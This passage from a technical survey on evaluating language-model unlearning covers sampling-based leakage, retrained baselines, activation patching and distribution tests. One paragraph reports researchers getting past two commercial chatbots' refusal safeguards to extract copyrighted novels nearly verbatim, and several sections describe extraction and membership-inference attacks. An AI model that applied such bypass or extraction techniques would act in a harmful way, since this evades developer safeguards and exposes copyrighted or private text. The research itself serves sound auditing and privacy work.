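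The same idea works for graded scores such as ROUGE-L. If three answers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and $k = 2$, the highest scores in the three possible pairs are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The estimate is their average, 0.7.

Reisizadeh and colleagues applied the measure to TOFU's invented authors, MUSE's news articles and WMDP's biology questions. They drew 200 answers to each question and varied both temperature and top-p between 0 and 1. Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, leakage rose steeply with $k$ when top-p was 1 but hardly grew when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, presumably because sampling with such a low top-p rarely selects anything but the most probable token.

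This growth doesn't show up in averages over single answers. After unlearning with NPO, 19% of the TOFU questions leaked under greedy decoding, and 20.5% of sampled answers leaked. But with sampling, the leak rate rose from 0% to 10.7% for questions that were safe under greedy decoding, and fell from 100% to 62.4% for those that had leaked. The rise helps someone who can ask repeatedly a lot, while the fall hinders them little.

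### The retrained model leaks too

For the main TOFU comparison, a model of one billion parameters had to forget 20 of the 200 authors. An entailment model, which is a program that judges whether one text implies another, flagged an answer as a leak if it implied the correct one. With temperature and top-p both at 1, the leak rates were:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
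| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The retrained model never saw the answers, yet with 128 attempts per question it "leaked" 62% of them. Some answers are easy to guess. One question asks how the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies in terms of gender, and the expected answer, that Hsiao is part of the LGBTQ+ community, is already hinted at in the question. The retrained model was also trained on 180 other authors whom GPT-4 invented in the same style, which makes its guesses more likely to be the right sort of answer. Repeated attempts raise the rate further, because a model that guesses an answer only 2% of the time has a 92%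 chance of producing it at least once in 128 attempts.

Names are harder to guess. Another question asks which author was born in Tel Aviv on a certain date, and the correct answer is Moshe Ben-David. At a low temperature, even the most revealing of the retrained model's 128 answers gave the wrong name, "Amos Golan", while the NPO model produced the right one. A leak on this question is therefore much better evidence of retention than a leak on the question about Hsiao.

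The judge may also be too lenient, and taking the worst of many answers magnifies its mistakes. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, 47% of questions will have at least one false alarm in 128 attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues saw much the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so a quirk of the entailment model is unlikely to explain everything, though both judges could accept the same vague answers. Finding out how much of the 0.622 is guessing and how much is misjudgment would require reading a sample of the retrained model's flagged answers.

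Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods create only an "illusion" of forgetting, because the content comes back with enough sampling. This conclusion treats zero as the target, which would make NPO's 0.745 about 75 points too high. It is 12 points higher than the retrained model's result. The original model exceeds the retrained one by 26 points, of which NPO removed 14 and GradDiff only 5. Forgetting is therefore still incomplete for these two methods, but the shortfall is smaller than when measured against zero.

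Under greedy decoding, BLUR-NPO leaked about one percentage point more than the retrained model. When Reisizadeh and colleagues averaged over sampled answers, it leaked nearly six points less (11.1% against 16.8%). It leaked less at every $k$, so its leaks are not evidence that it retains more than a model that never saw the authors. Whether BLUR-NPO appears to have forgotten too little or too much therefore depends on the decoding method.

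LoUK comes closest to the retrained model at $k = 128$, with 0.602. At $k = 1$, however, it leaks less than a third as often as the retrained model. Reporting only the $k = 128$ result would make the match look nearly perfect, so it is safer to compare whole curves. The comparison also uses only one retrained model, and another might differ by a few points.

RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, has the lowest score. It samples 20 answers to each forget-set question, adds any leaking answers to the forget set, unlearns again, and repeats the cycle three times. The resulting model still works, since it did slightly better than the retrained model on questions about the other authors. But it gives the right answer within 128 attempts for only 4% of the forget-set questions, while a model without the knowledge would do so by chance for 62%. The most likely explanation is that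 training taught the model to avoid those answers.

That may be what a developer wants if the goal is non-disclosure, although the result covers only the questions and the judge that RULE also used in training. If the claim is that the content was removed, the result is evidence against it. Reisizadeh and colleagues define success as low leakage on the first attempt and slow growth in leakage over further attempts, with no lower limit for either. By that standard, four of the seven unlearning methods in the table beat retraining at $k = 128$.

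The news articles raise the same difficulty. NPO's score there rose from 0.23 at $k = 1$ to 0.94 at $k = 128$, but the main comparison doesn't include the retrained model. Individual examples show that this model can also leak. When asked for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, it gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 answers. Changing the last digit is a natural guess, and other articles may have mentioned the route.

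The rise in RMU's multiple-choice accuracy that Reisizadeh and colleagues report on WMDP could come from guessing. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts, and a 99% chance in 16. The paper's free-form test is more informative. When answers were sampled with high randomness, a second model found relevant knowledge in RMU's answers more often as $k$ grew. NPO's score stayed at zero, but its answers were gibberish.

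### How much one leak proves

If we treat the averages in the TOFU table as probabilities for a typical question, we can calculate likelihood ratios from them. When an auditor asks a question 128 times, the right answer appears at least once with probability 0.886 for a model that still holds everything and 0.622 for one that never saw the data. Seeing the right answer therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4 in favour of retention, which raises a 50% probability of retention to 59%. A leak on the first attempt is slightly stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1.7.

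Whether finding no leak is evidence of forgetting depends on the alternative being considered. The probability of finding no leak is 0.378 for the retrained model and 0.114 for the original, so this result favours forgetting over retention by a factor of 3.3. But the probability is 0.959 for a model trained with RULE, so the same result favours suppression over forgetting by a factor of 2.5.

Many questions together are more informative than one, provided that the auditor knows the baseline. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, took theirs from text that the model had never seen. They used two scores. Memorization accuracy is essentially the exact memorization defined above. Extraction likelihood lets the model continue a text $x$ of $T$ tokens from every possible starting point and averages the overlap with the true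 continuation:

$$\text{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \text{Overlap}_n\big(f(x_{<t}),\, x_{\geq t}\big).$$

Here $f(x_{<t})$ is the model's greedy continuation, and the overlap is the share of its $n$-token runs that also occur in the real one. Jang and colleagues set $n$ to 10. They computed both scores for 10,000 unseen texts and took the averages as thresholds. A text counts as forgotten once it is at or below both. For a model of 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were:

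| | Extraction likelihood | Memorization accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set, original model | 67.6% | 92.2% |
| Average unseen text (threshold) | 5.7% | 33.3% |
| Forget set, unlearned model | 1.9% | 30.4% |

Jang and colleagues found that the original model correctly predicted a third of the tokens even in texts it was not trained on. The original model is a reasonable stand-in for a retrained one here because the forget set had only 32 texts of 200 tokens each.

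The threshold has no lower limit, however, so a model that has unlearned too much still passes. The threshold can also be wrong for a particular kind of text. Jang and colleagues chose their forget sets from passages known to be easy to extract, such as software licences, while the unseen texts followed the mix of the whole training corpus. A retrained model would predict a licence much better than average text, because other licences contain the same sentences, so forcing the score down to the average would push the model past the retrained one. In one of their examples, the text to forget is a list of a publisher's offices around the world. After unlearning, the model reproduced about 3% of the rest of the list and drifted into phrases such as "PublishersPublishers". Many books print lists of this kind, so a model retrained without that single copy might well have predicted the addresses.

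Researchers still use thresholds computed on text outside the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes this approach for near-verbatim passages, whose probability must exceed the threshold.

### Long passages and whole books

A model is much less likely to reproduce a long passage by chance than a short one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

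The researchers then checked how often passages from unseen books would pass the threshold. They tested about 62,000 windows from one novel published after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached even a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested a book on Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. Passages passed in only four small areas of the book, which contained widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama.

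This gap makes a long verbatim passage far stronger evidence than a correct short answer. A likelihood ratio of 1.4 should barely change an auditor's belief, but when an ordinary passage from a novel passes the threshold, chance is not a plausible explanation.

Most of the models memorized little of most of the books, but the averages don't show the exceptions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reproduced about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained the books, yet it had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Starting from the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book. An unlearning audit that samples passages at random from a large forget set could miss a book that the model has memorized almost entirely.

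A verbatim passage shows that the model has the text, but not where the text came from. This is clearest for texts that repeat standard wording. Liu and colleagues found that retrained models still completed some deleted passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) followed up that experiment with a one-billion-parameter Olmo model and found that many of the memorized passages were licences and other boilerplate. Models can also learn original prose indirectly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of a recent text, for example with half of the tokens replaced at random. Some of the models could then write out the undamaged text, which they had never been trained on.

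If an unlearned model recites a page of a deleted novel, non-disclosure has failed. Removal may still have succeeded, because the model could have learned the page from reviews and fan sites in the retain set that quote it.

An extraction test may fail because of the prompt, even if the model has memorized the text. Cooper and colleagues (2025) could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The weights were the same in both tests, so a developer who used only short prefixes would have missed most of the memorized text.

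Chat models add another obstacle, because they tend to reply to a prefix instead of continuing it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. Two of the models complied at once. The other two refused until Ahmed and colleagues found a way around their safeguards. Since the training data was secret, they counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. In single runs on the first Harry Potter novel, with different settings for each model, they recovered these shares of the book:

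| Model | Share of the book | Safeguards bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of the experiments with other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 reproduced text from Harry Potter up to the end of the first chapter and then refused to continue, so its low figure doesn't show that it had memorized little of the novel.

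## Comparison with the original model

Unlearning always starts from the original model, so a developer can run any test on that model too and measure how far the score has fallen. But because the original model was trained on the forget set, this comparison can't establish how far the score should have fallen.

### How far a score fell

The simplest comparison is the relative drop. If the original model scores $O$ on a test of the forget set and the unlearned model scores $U$, then

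$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{O - U}{O}.$$

Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation*, call the relative drop from the original model's score the forgetting rate and apply it to image classifiers. A fall from 80% to 20%, for example, is a forgetting rate of 75%.

The right drop varies widely between tests. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two small models on three collections of text, then made retrained models by fine-tuning again without a tenth of each collection. They gave every model the first half of each deleted text and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the second half, using ROUGE-L. The last column follows from their scores:

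| Collection | Model | Original | Retrained | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Llama-2-7B | 0.675 | 0.212 | 69% |
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.473 | 0.296 | 37% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.429 | 0.278 | 35% |
| WMDP | Llama-2-7B | 0.313 | 0.222 | 29% |
| TOFU | Llama-2-7B | 0.588 | 0.420 | 29% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.566 | 0.437 | 23% |

Suppose a developer unlearns two Llama models, one trained on MUSE and the other on TOFU, and each model's score falls by 69%. The MUSE model ends at 0.21, which matches the score of a retrained model. The TOFU model ends at 0.18, which is far below the target because a retrained model scores more than twice as high. A reader who sees only the relative drops would think the two models had forgotten equally well.

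With the retrained model's score $R$, one can calculate how much of the necessary distance a model has covered:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{O - U}{O - R}.$$

This is about 100% for the MUSE model and 240% for the TOFU model. The relative drop is the same formula with $R = 0$, so it is reasonable only where a model that never saw the data would score close to zero, as is the case for verbatim copying. When Wu and colleagues counted only exact continuations, no retrained model scored above 1.3%, and the right drop was between 87% and 97% in all six cases.

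The assumption fails badly for image classifiers, because a model trained without a particular photograph of a cat can usually still recognise it from the other cats it was trained on. Zuo and colleagues are aware of this. When they compare output distributions, they use the original model in place of the retrained one, reasoning that removing a little data barely changes a model. But if the two models are that similar, the right forgetting rate is close to zero, and a high rate is a sign that unlearning has damaged the model.

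### Whether the test can detect the knowledge

The original model is more useful as a check on the test. If it also scores poorly, a poor score after unlearning is not evidence of forgetting, as with the membership attack in *UNO*.

One way to pass this check is to keep only the questions that the original model gets right. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) does this when it tries to recover forgotten knowledge with reworded prompts, and the RWKU benchmark selected its questions in a similar way. But this selection raises the baseline, which is the score of a model that never saw the data. Suppose any model can guess the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the original knows 40 more. The tester keeps those 60 questions, and the baseline rises from 20% to 33%.

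Comparison with the original model is a weak check in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). The original model correctly answered only 26.7% of the TOFU questions about the authors to be forgotten, and the unlearned models between 13.0% and 22.4%. In the same group's earlier *Leak@k* experiments, a retrained model of similar size scored 8.3%. If a retrained model scored the same here, only about 18 points would separate it from the original, which leaves little room to tell five unlearning methods apart.

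The original model must score high on the questions for them to be a useful test of unlearning, but a high score is not enough, because the questions may contain clues that would let any model do well. The original model's score sets the top of the scale, but the score of a model that never learned the material remains unknown.

### Whether other skills survived

Testers also use the original model as the standard for everything the unlearned model should keep. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, for example, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) divide each unlearned model's general performance by the original model's when they rank methods.

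This standard may be too strict, since a retrained model could lose some related skills too, as with RWKU's questions about neighbours. *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered accuracy on three groups of questions about other material by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points relative to the original model. If retraining would have lowered accuracy on the first group by 4 points, only 5.3 points of the loss there were avoidable.

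The size of this error depends on the forget set. For MUSE's randomly chosen BBC articles, the retrained model did about as well as the original on questions about retained articles, so the original was a fair standard. If the forget set contained most of the research literature on viruses, requiring an unlearned model to match the original's virology score would favor methods that leave the knowledge in place and block certain answers.

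An unlearned model can also score higher than the original on retained data. In the 2026 experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues, the original answered 30.9% of the questions about retained authors, while the GradDiff model answered 35.0% and the RMU model 35.4%. GradDiff includes extra training on the retain set, which may explain its gain. A model that improves in this way can still get worse at something the tester didn't measure.

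### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo used the original model in another way, to examine the unlearned model's internal states. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which the next layer revises. The last hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. Because the two models have the same architecture, a tester can copy a hidden state from the unlearned model into the original and run the original's remaining layers on it. Researchers call this activation patching. If the original still gives the right answer a high probability, the copied state still contains what the original needs to produce that answer.

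The test has two stages, which the tester repeats for every question and every layer:

1. Baseline: she gives the original model a question with its correct answer and records the log-probability of each token in the part that matters, such as "historical fiction" in a sentence about an author's genre. She then runs the retrained model on the same text, copies its hidden states at one layer into the original at the positions where the original predicts those tokens, and measures how far the log-probabilities fall.
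2. Measurement: she does the same with the hidden states of the unlearned model.

If the relevant part of the answer has $T$ tokens, and token $t$ has log-probability $s_t$ normally and $s_t^{(l)}$ after the replacement at layer $l$, the average fall is

$$\Delta_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s_t^{(l)}\right).$$

Write $\Delta_l^R$ for the fall with the retrained model's states and $\Delta_l^U$ for the fall with the unlearned model's. The tester ignores layers where $\Delta_l^R$ is 0.05 or less, because replacing the state there makes almost no difference. In the 16-layer model that Lee, Kim and Jo used most, this left about 11 layers per question. For each remaining layer she computes a ratio, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

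$$r_l = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{\Delta_l^U}{\Delta_l^R}\right)\right).$$

A ratio of 1 means that the unlearned model's state is no more helpful to the original than the retrained model's, and 0 means that it is as good as the original's own. The score for the question is an average that gives more weight to layers where the retrained model's states caused a larger fall:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^R\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^R}.$$

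The model's Unlearning Depth Score is the mean over all questions.

Lee, Kim and Jo work through the "historical fiction" question for a model trained to prefer "I don't know" answers. They compare their score with a simpler internal reading, the logit lens, which feeds a hidden state straight into the original model's output step and skips the layers in between. These are some of the layers:

| Layer | Fall with retrained model's state | Fall with unlearned model's state | Ratio | Ratio by logit lens |
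|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 15 (last) | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Whole question | | | 0.21 | 0.80 |

Passing the retrained model's layer-13 hidden state through the original model's remaining layers reduced the probability of a typical answer token by a factor of about 3.7. The unlearned model's state reduced it by a factor of only 1.3. The logit lens, which applies the output step directly to the hidden state, indicated that the unlearned model's knowledge at that layer was completely gone. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning had changed the form of the hidden states, so the output step could no longer decode them directly, but the original model's remaining layers could still use them. The two methods agree exactly at the last layer because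 there are no further layers to apply.

In the baseline stage, the retrained model's states substantially lowered the probability of the answer when inserted into the original at the same layers. This shows that the original's later layers don't supply the answer regardless of the state they receive. However, the retrained model's states may fit the original poorly for reasons unrelated to the missing fact, because retraining, unlike unlearning, doesn't start from the original's weights. Such a mismatch would make every unlearned model appear to have retained more than it has.

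The validation helps here. Lee, Kim and Jo scored models that had trained on all, most, half or none of TOFU's 20 forgotten authors:

| Share of the forget set the model never saw | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The top and bottom rows hold almost by definition, because they compare the original with itself and the retrained model with itself. The middle rows are the real test. Their models started again from the base model, so a serious mismatch would have pushed their scores well above 0.10 and 0.50, but the largest excess is about 0.05. These models differ only in their training data, though, so the table doesn't show that the score is equally accurate for models that an unlearning method has distorted. The score ranked first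 in the same paper's comparison of 20 metrics.

Scores for individual questions can reveal patterns, but they need careful interpretation. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", the average score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes" and so changes deeper layers. A simpler explanation may be where the test measures the answer. For a yes-or-no question, it measures the first word, which is where the model learned to begin its refusal. For a name, the test first supplies words such as "The author's full name is", so the measurement starts after the point where the model would begin to refuse.

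The upper limit of 1 also hides over-unlearning, as Lee, Kim and Jo acknowledge. One model unlearned with UNDIAL had a high depth score of 0.87, but it scored 0.09 on a scale where 1 means that membership inference gives the same result as on the retrained model. The original model could make little use of its hidden states, yet its outputs still differed greatly from those of a retrained model.

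### Ranking without a retrained model

The baseline stage requires the retrained model, which is usually unavailable. Lee, Kim and Jo therefore tried the measurement stage alone, averaging $\Delta_l^U$ over all layers and questions. This ranked 150 models from eight unlearning methods in almost the same order as the full score did. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.994, where 1 means identical order, and 96.7% of the models were within ten places of their full-score rank.

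Much of this agreement follows from the formula. When none of the ratios reaches its limits, the weights cancel, and the score for a question becomes

$$\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^U}{\sum_l \Delta_l^R}.$$

For each question, the denominator depends only on the original and retrained models, so it is the same for all 150 unlearned models. Dividing every model's result by the same number can't change their order. Small differences in order come from the limits, the choice of layers and the averaging over questions. The correlation is therefore likely to be high in other experiments too, but it isn't independent evidence that the ranking is right.

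Without a retrained model, there is no reference for judging how large the fall should be. Suppose three unlearned models have average falls of 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0. If the retrained model's fall would be 0.9, the second model matches it and the third has overshot. If it would be 2.5, all three still retain some of what they should have forgotten. Ranking the models by their average fall puts the third first in both cases.

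A developer can use such a ranking to choose between methods or settings if all the candidates share the same original model and forget set. She also needs to exclude damaged models by other means, because a hidden state full of noise lowers the probability of the right answer more than one that just lacks the answer. She can't compare results across forget sets, because the missing denominator differs between them. Even the top-ranked model may not have forgotten the target data, since all the candidates may be poor.

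An auditor who receives one finished model has no other models to rank it against. She still has a zero point, because copying the original model's own states into it causes no fall. If the unlearned model's states also cause almost no fall on a name that is hard to guess, that is good evidence of retention. If the answer is easy to guess, a retrained model's states would cause almost no fall either. The baseline stage would normally remove easily guessed questions, as it did for 6 of the 400 in TOFU, but without it the auditor has to find them herself. A large fall is harder to interpret, because it could mean removal, partial removal or damage.

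### Other readings of hidden states

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, used a different measure, called J-Access. They asked questions that referred to a forgotten author without naming them, translated the hidden states in the middle and later layers into words, and checked whether part of the name was among the ten most likely tokens. They counted only questions where the model didn't output the name. They scaled the scores so that the retrained model got 0 and the original got 1.

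Of 398 publicly released unlearned models, 85% had more access to the names than the retrained model did, and the median score was 0.69. So even the best-ranked model in a small comparison may be far from the target. J-Access and the Unlearning Depth Score mostly agreed on which models had retained more, with a correlation of −0.72 (negative because a high depth score means less retention). But J-Access couldn't predict which individual facts would return after further training, so it is of little help to a patient who asks about a particular diagnosis.

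Goel, Ritter and Gurevych propose a measure that may not need the retrained model in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026). They train two simple classifiers to tell forget-set texts from other texts, one on the original model's hidden states and one on the unlearned model's, and require the two to agree. The "residual knowledge" is the information about membership that both classifiers can extract. Its maximum is one bit if the two groups of texts are equally large. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent and 0.08 after RMU. Retrained models scored between 0.002 and 0.003 bits in three model families.

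If retrained models always score near zero, an auditor knows the target score without having to retrain a model. Goel and colleagues showed this only for fine-tuned models on TOFU. The result may not hold elsewhere, because a classifier could also separate two groups of texts by their subject matter. The method gives a lower bound, so a high value is a stronger reason to reject a model than a low value is to accept it.

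Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026) test for content instead of membership. For each layer of an unlearned model, they train a new output step on 80% of the forget-set questions and test whether it can answer the other 20%. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the NPO model answered 2004, but the new output step at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. On all three benchmarks they tried, hidden layers generally revealed more than the models' ordinary answers.

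They also prove that such a gap is possible in principle. The final step of a language model turns a list of scores, one per token, into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Information stored in a direction of the hidden state that shifts all scores equally is therefore invisible in the output. If the shifts are equal to within $\varepsilon$, the output reveals at most an amount of information proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, however much the hidden state contains.

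The proof doesn't establish how much knowledge remains hidden in real models, and the experiments have no retrained model as a control. Training the new output step on 80% of the forget set fits it to the kind of answer the questions require, so it would probably get some of the remaining questions right even with hidden states from a model that never saw the data. The gap between hidden layers and ordinary answers suggests that unlearning left some knowledge behind, but its size doesn't measure how much.

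Results for RMU differ between papers. Goel and colleagues found less residual knowledge after RMU than after any of the four other methods they tested. Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026) found that RMU leaked more than NPO on hazardous biology, and the RMU models that Song and colleagues tested had a median J-Access score of 0.88, above the overall median. Part of the difference may come from what each test measures and in which layers. Settings also matter, since two of Song and colleagues' RMU models scored 0.05 and 0.59. A good result for a method in one paper is therefore weak evidence about a particular model unlearned with that method.

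Song and colleagues trained models to score well on these readings by adding a penalty for J-Access during unlearning, but the models only learned to keep the names from showing up in the test. The J-Access score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, while the depth score hardly changed and the share of forgotten answers that returned after brief further training rose from 28% to 39%.

Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026) had more success with PARS, a method that trains models against their own output steps, but one of its results looks like over-unlearning. On the Min-K%++ membership score, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6, which the paper counts as the best result. The exact target is unknown without the retrained model's score, but a value so far from all the others would probably make the deleted texts easy to identify.

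### What the two models reveal together

Comparing the original and unlearned models can reveal what deleted texts said, as well as whether they were in the training data. Wu and colleagues recovered more of the deleted text from the two models together than from the original alone, even though the second model had been retrained without that text. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, found that access to both versions of an image classifier also makes it easier to tell whose pictures remain in the training data, which exposes people who never asked for deletion. The defences tested in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* had limited effect.

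A successful attack of this kind isn't evidence that unlearning failed, because the attack can also succeed against an exactly retrained model. The original model supplies the deleted information, and the second model helps to locate it. If the original's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded. If they are private, she must either delete the original, which makes every comparison in this section impossible, or keep it for auditors, which means storing a model that still contains the patient's record.

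## Substitutes for the retrained model

Since the original model can't supply the baseline, a developer who can't retrain needs a substitute that wasn't trained on the forget set. Yoon and colleagues allow comparison with "a principled proxy". Possible proxies are the base model, an earlier checkpoint, a smaller retrained model, and a public model that someone else pretrained without the material. Developers can also plant data at random before training, which lets them calculate the baseline.

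### The base model with a correction

If the forget set entered in fine-tuning, the base model never saw it, and for open models anyone can download the base model. But the base model never saw the retain set either, so it also differs from a retrained model. Miao and colleagues try to estimate this difference and subtract it. They call their test DCUE (Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation), and it has five steps:

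1. Find the core tokens, which are the part of each answer that matters. A chat model turns the answer into a fill-in-the-blank question and picks out the words that fill the blank. In "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer", the core tokens are "civil" and "engineer".
2. Give the question and its correct answer to both the unlearned model and the base model, and record the probability that each assigns to every core token.
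3. Compute the KS statistic between the two models' probabilities on the forget set. Call it $S_F$.
4. Compute the same statistic on validation questions that played no part in fine-tuning. Call it $S_V$. It estimates how far fine-tuning on the retain set moves a model's confidence on material it never saw.
5. Subtract the second distance from the first, stopping at zero, and convert the result to a p-value.

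With $n$ core tokens from each model, the last step is

$$S = \max(0,\, S_F - S_V), \qquad p = 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{k-1}e^{-k^2 n S^2}.$$

Suppose the forget set has 400 core tokens. At the value where the two models' cumulative distributions are furthest apart, 70% of the base model's probabilities lie at or below that value, compared with 30% of the unlearned model's, so $S_F$ is 0.40. If $S_V$ is 0.15, the corrected distance is 0.25 and the p-value is about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, so by this test the model has not forgotten. If $S_F$ were only 0.18, the corrected distance would be 0.03 and the p-value 0.99.

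Miao and colleagues compared DCUE with nine other metrics on a modified version of TOFU. They wanted a metric to give the retrained model the best possible score and the original model the worst. ROUGE-L on ordinary questions did poorly. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), their figures imply that the retrained Phi-1.5 model scored 0.42 and the original 0.47. DCUE gave the retrained model a p-value near 1 and the original a p-value near 0.

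Miao and colleagues also wanted scores to stay the same when a developer later fine-tunes the model on other data or unlearns something else. DCUE had perfect stability, while forget quality changed a lot after further unlearning. But they ran this comparison on the retrained model, whose corrected distance is already close to zero. Small changes near zero barely affect the p-value, so the result doesn't show that DCUE would be as stable for a partly unlearned model.

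To check the correction, they compared DCUE's estimated p-values with those calculated using the real retrained model. They drew 100 random validation sets and used each one to test both the original and the retrained model. The estimates closely matched the true values, with one outlier in 200 runs for Phi-1.5 and none for Llama-2-7B. This is good evidence that DCUE can distinguish a model that has forgotten everything from one that has forgotten nothing, but the test didn't cover models that have forgotten only part of the data or have unlearned too much.

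Miao and colleagues then tested six unlearning methods. These are the p-values for four of them, with the share of the data to be forgotten in the column headings:

| Model | Phi-1.5, 2% | Phi-1.5, 20% | Llama-2-7B, 2% | Llama-2-7B, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
| "I don't know" training | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| NPO | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
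| Gradient ascent | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵³ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| SimNPO | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵³ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁴² |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

They conclude that the unlearned models remain close to the original, and the distances used to compute the p-values support this. Inverting the formula shows that SimNPO's corrected distance in the last column is only about 9% below the original's, even though its p-value is 688 million times the original's.

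The same calculation shows how much the p-value depends on the amount of data. For the original Phi-1.5 model, the p-value falls from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-60}$ as the forget set grows from 2% to 20%. Assuming the number of core tokens also grew tenfold, the distance rose by only 14%. For Llama-2-7B, the p-value fell by more than 40 orders of magnitude even though the distance shrank by about a fifth. The p-values for forget sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and testers should report the distance as well.

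Conversely, the test can miss a failure when the forget set is small. With 40 core tokens instead of 400, the corrected distance of 0.25 from the earlier example gives a p-value of 0.16, so a model that clearly failed on a large forget set would pass on one patient's record.

The subtraction is also questionable, because KS distances don't record direction. Suppose 50% of the base model's probabilities are at or below 0.4. Fine-tuning on the retain set makes a model more confident, so the retrained model's figure is 30%. Unlearning has lowered the probabilities too far, so the unlearned model's figure is 70%. If the gaps are widest at 0.4, the KS distance from the base model to each of the other two is 0.2. If the validation distance is also 0.2, the corrected distance is zero and the p-value is 1, although the unlearned and retrained models are 0.4 apart.

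A ruined model could also pass if it assigns almost no probability to any correct answer. It would then be far from the base model on both the forget set and the validation questions, so the subtraction would cancel the damage.

DCUE can't be used if the forget set was in the pretraining data, because the base model has then seen it too. Otherwise, it is mainly useful to an outside auditor who lacks the retain set but has the deleted questions and some unused ones, and can get token probabilities from both models.

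### Earlier checkpoints and smaller models

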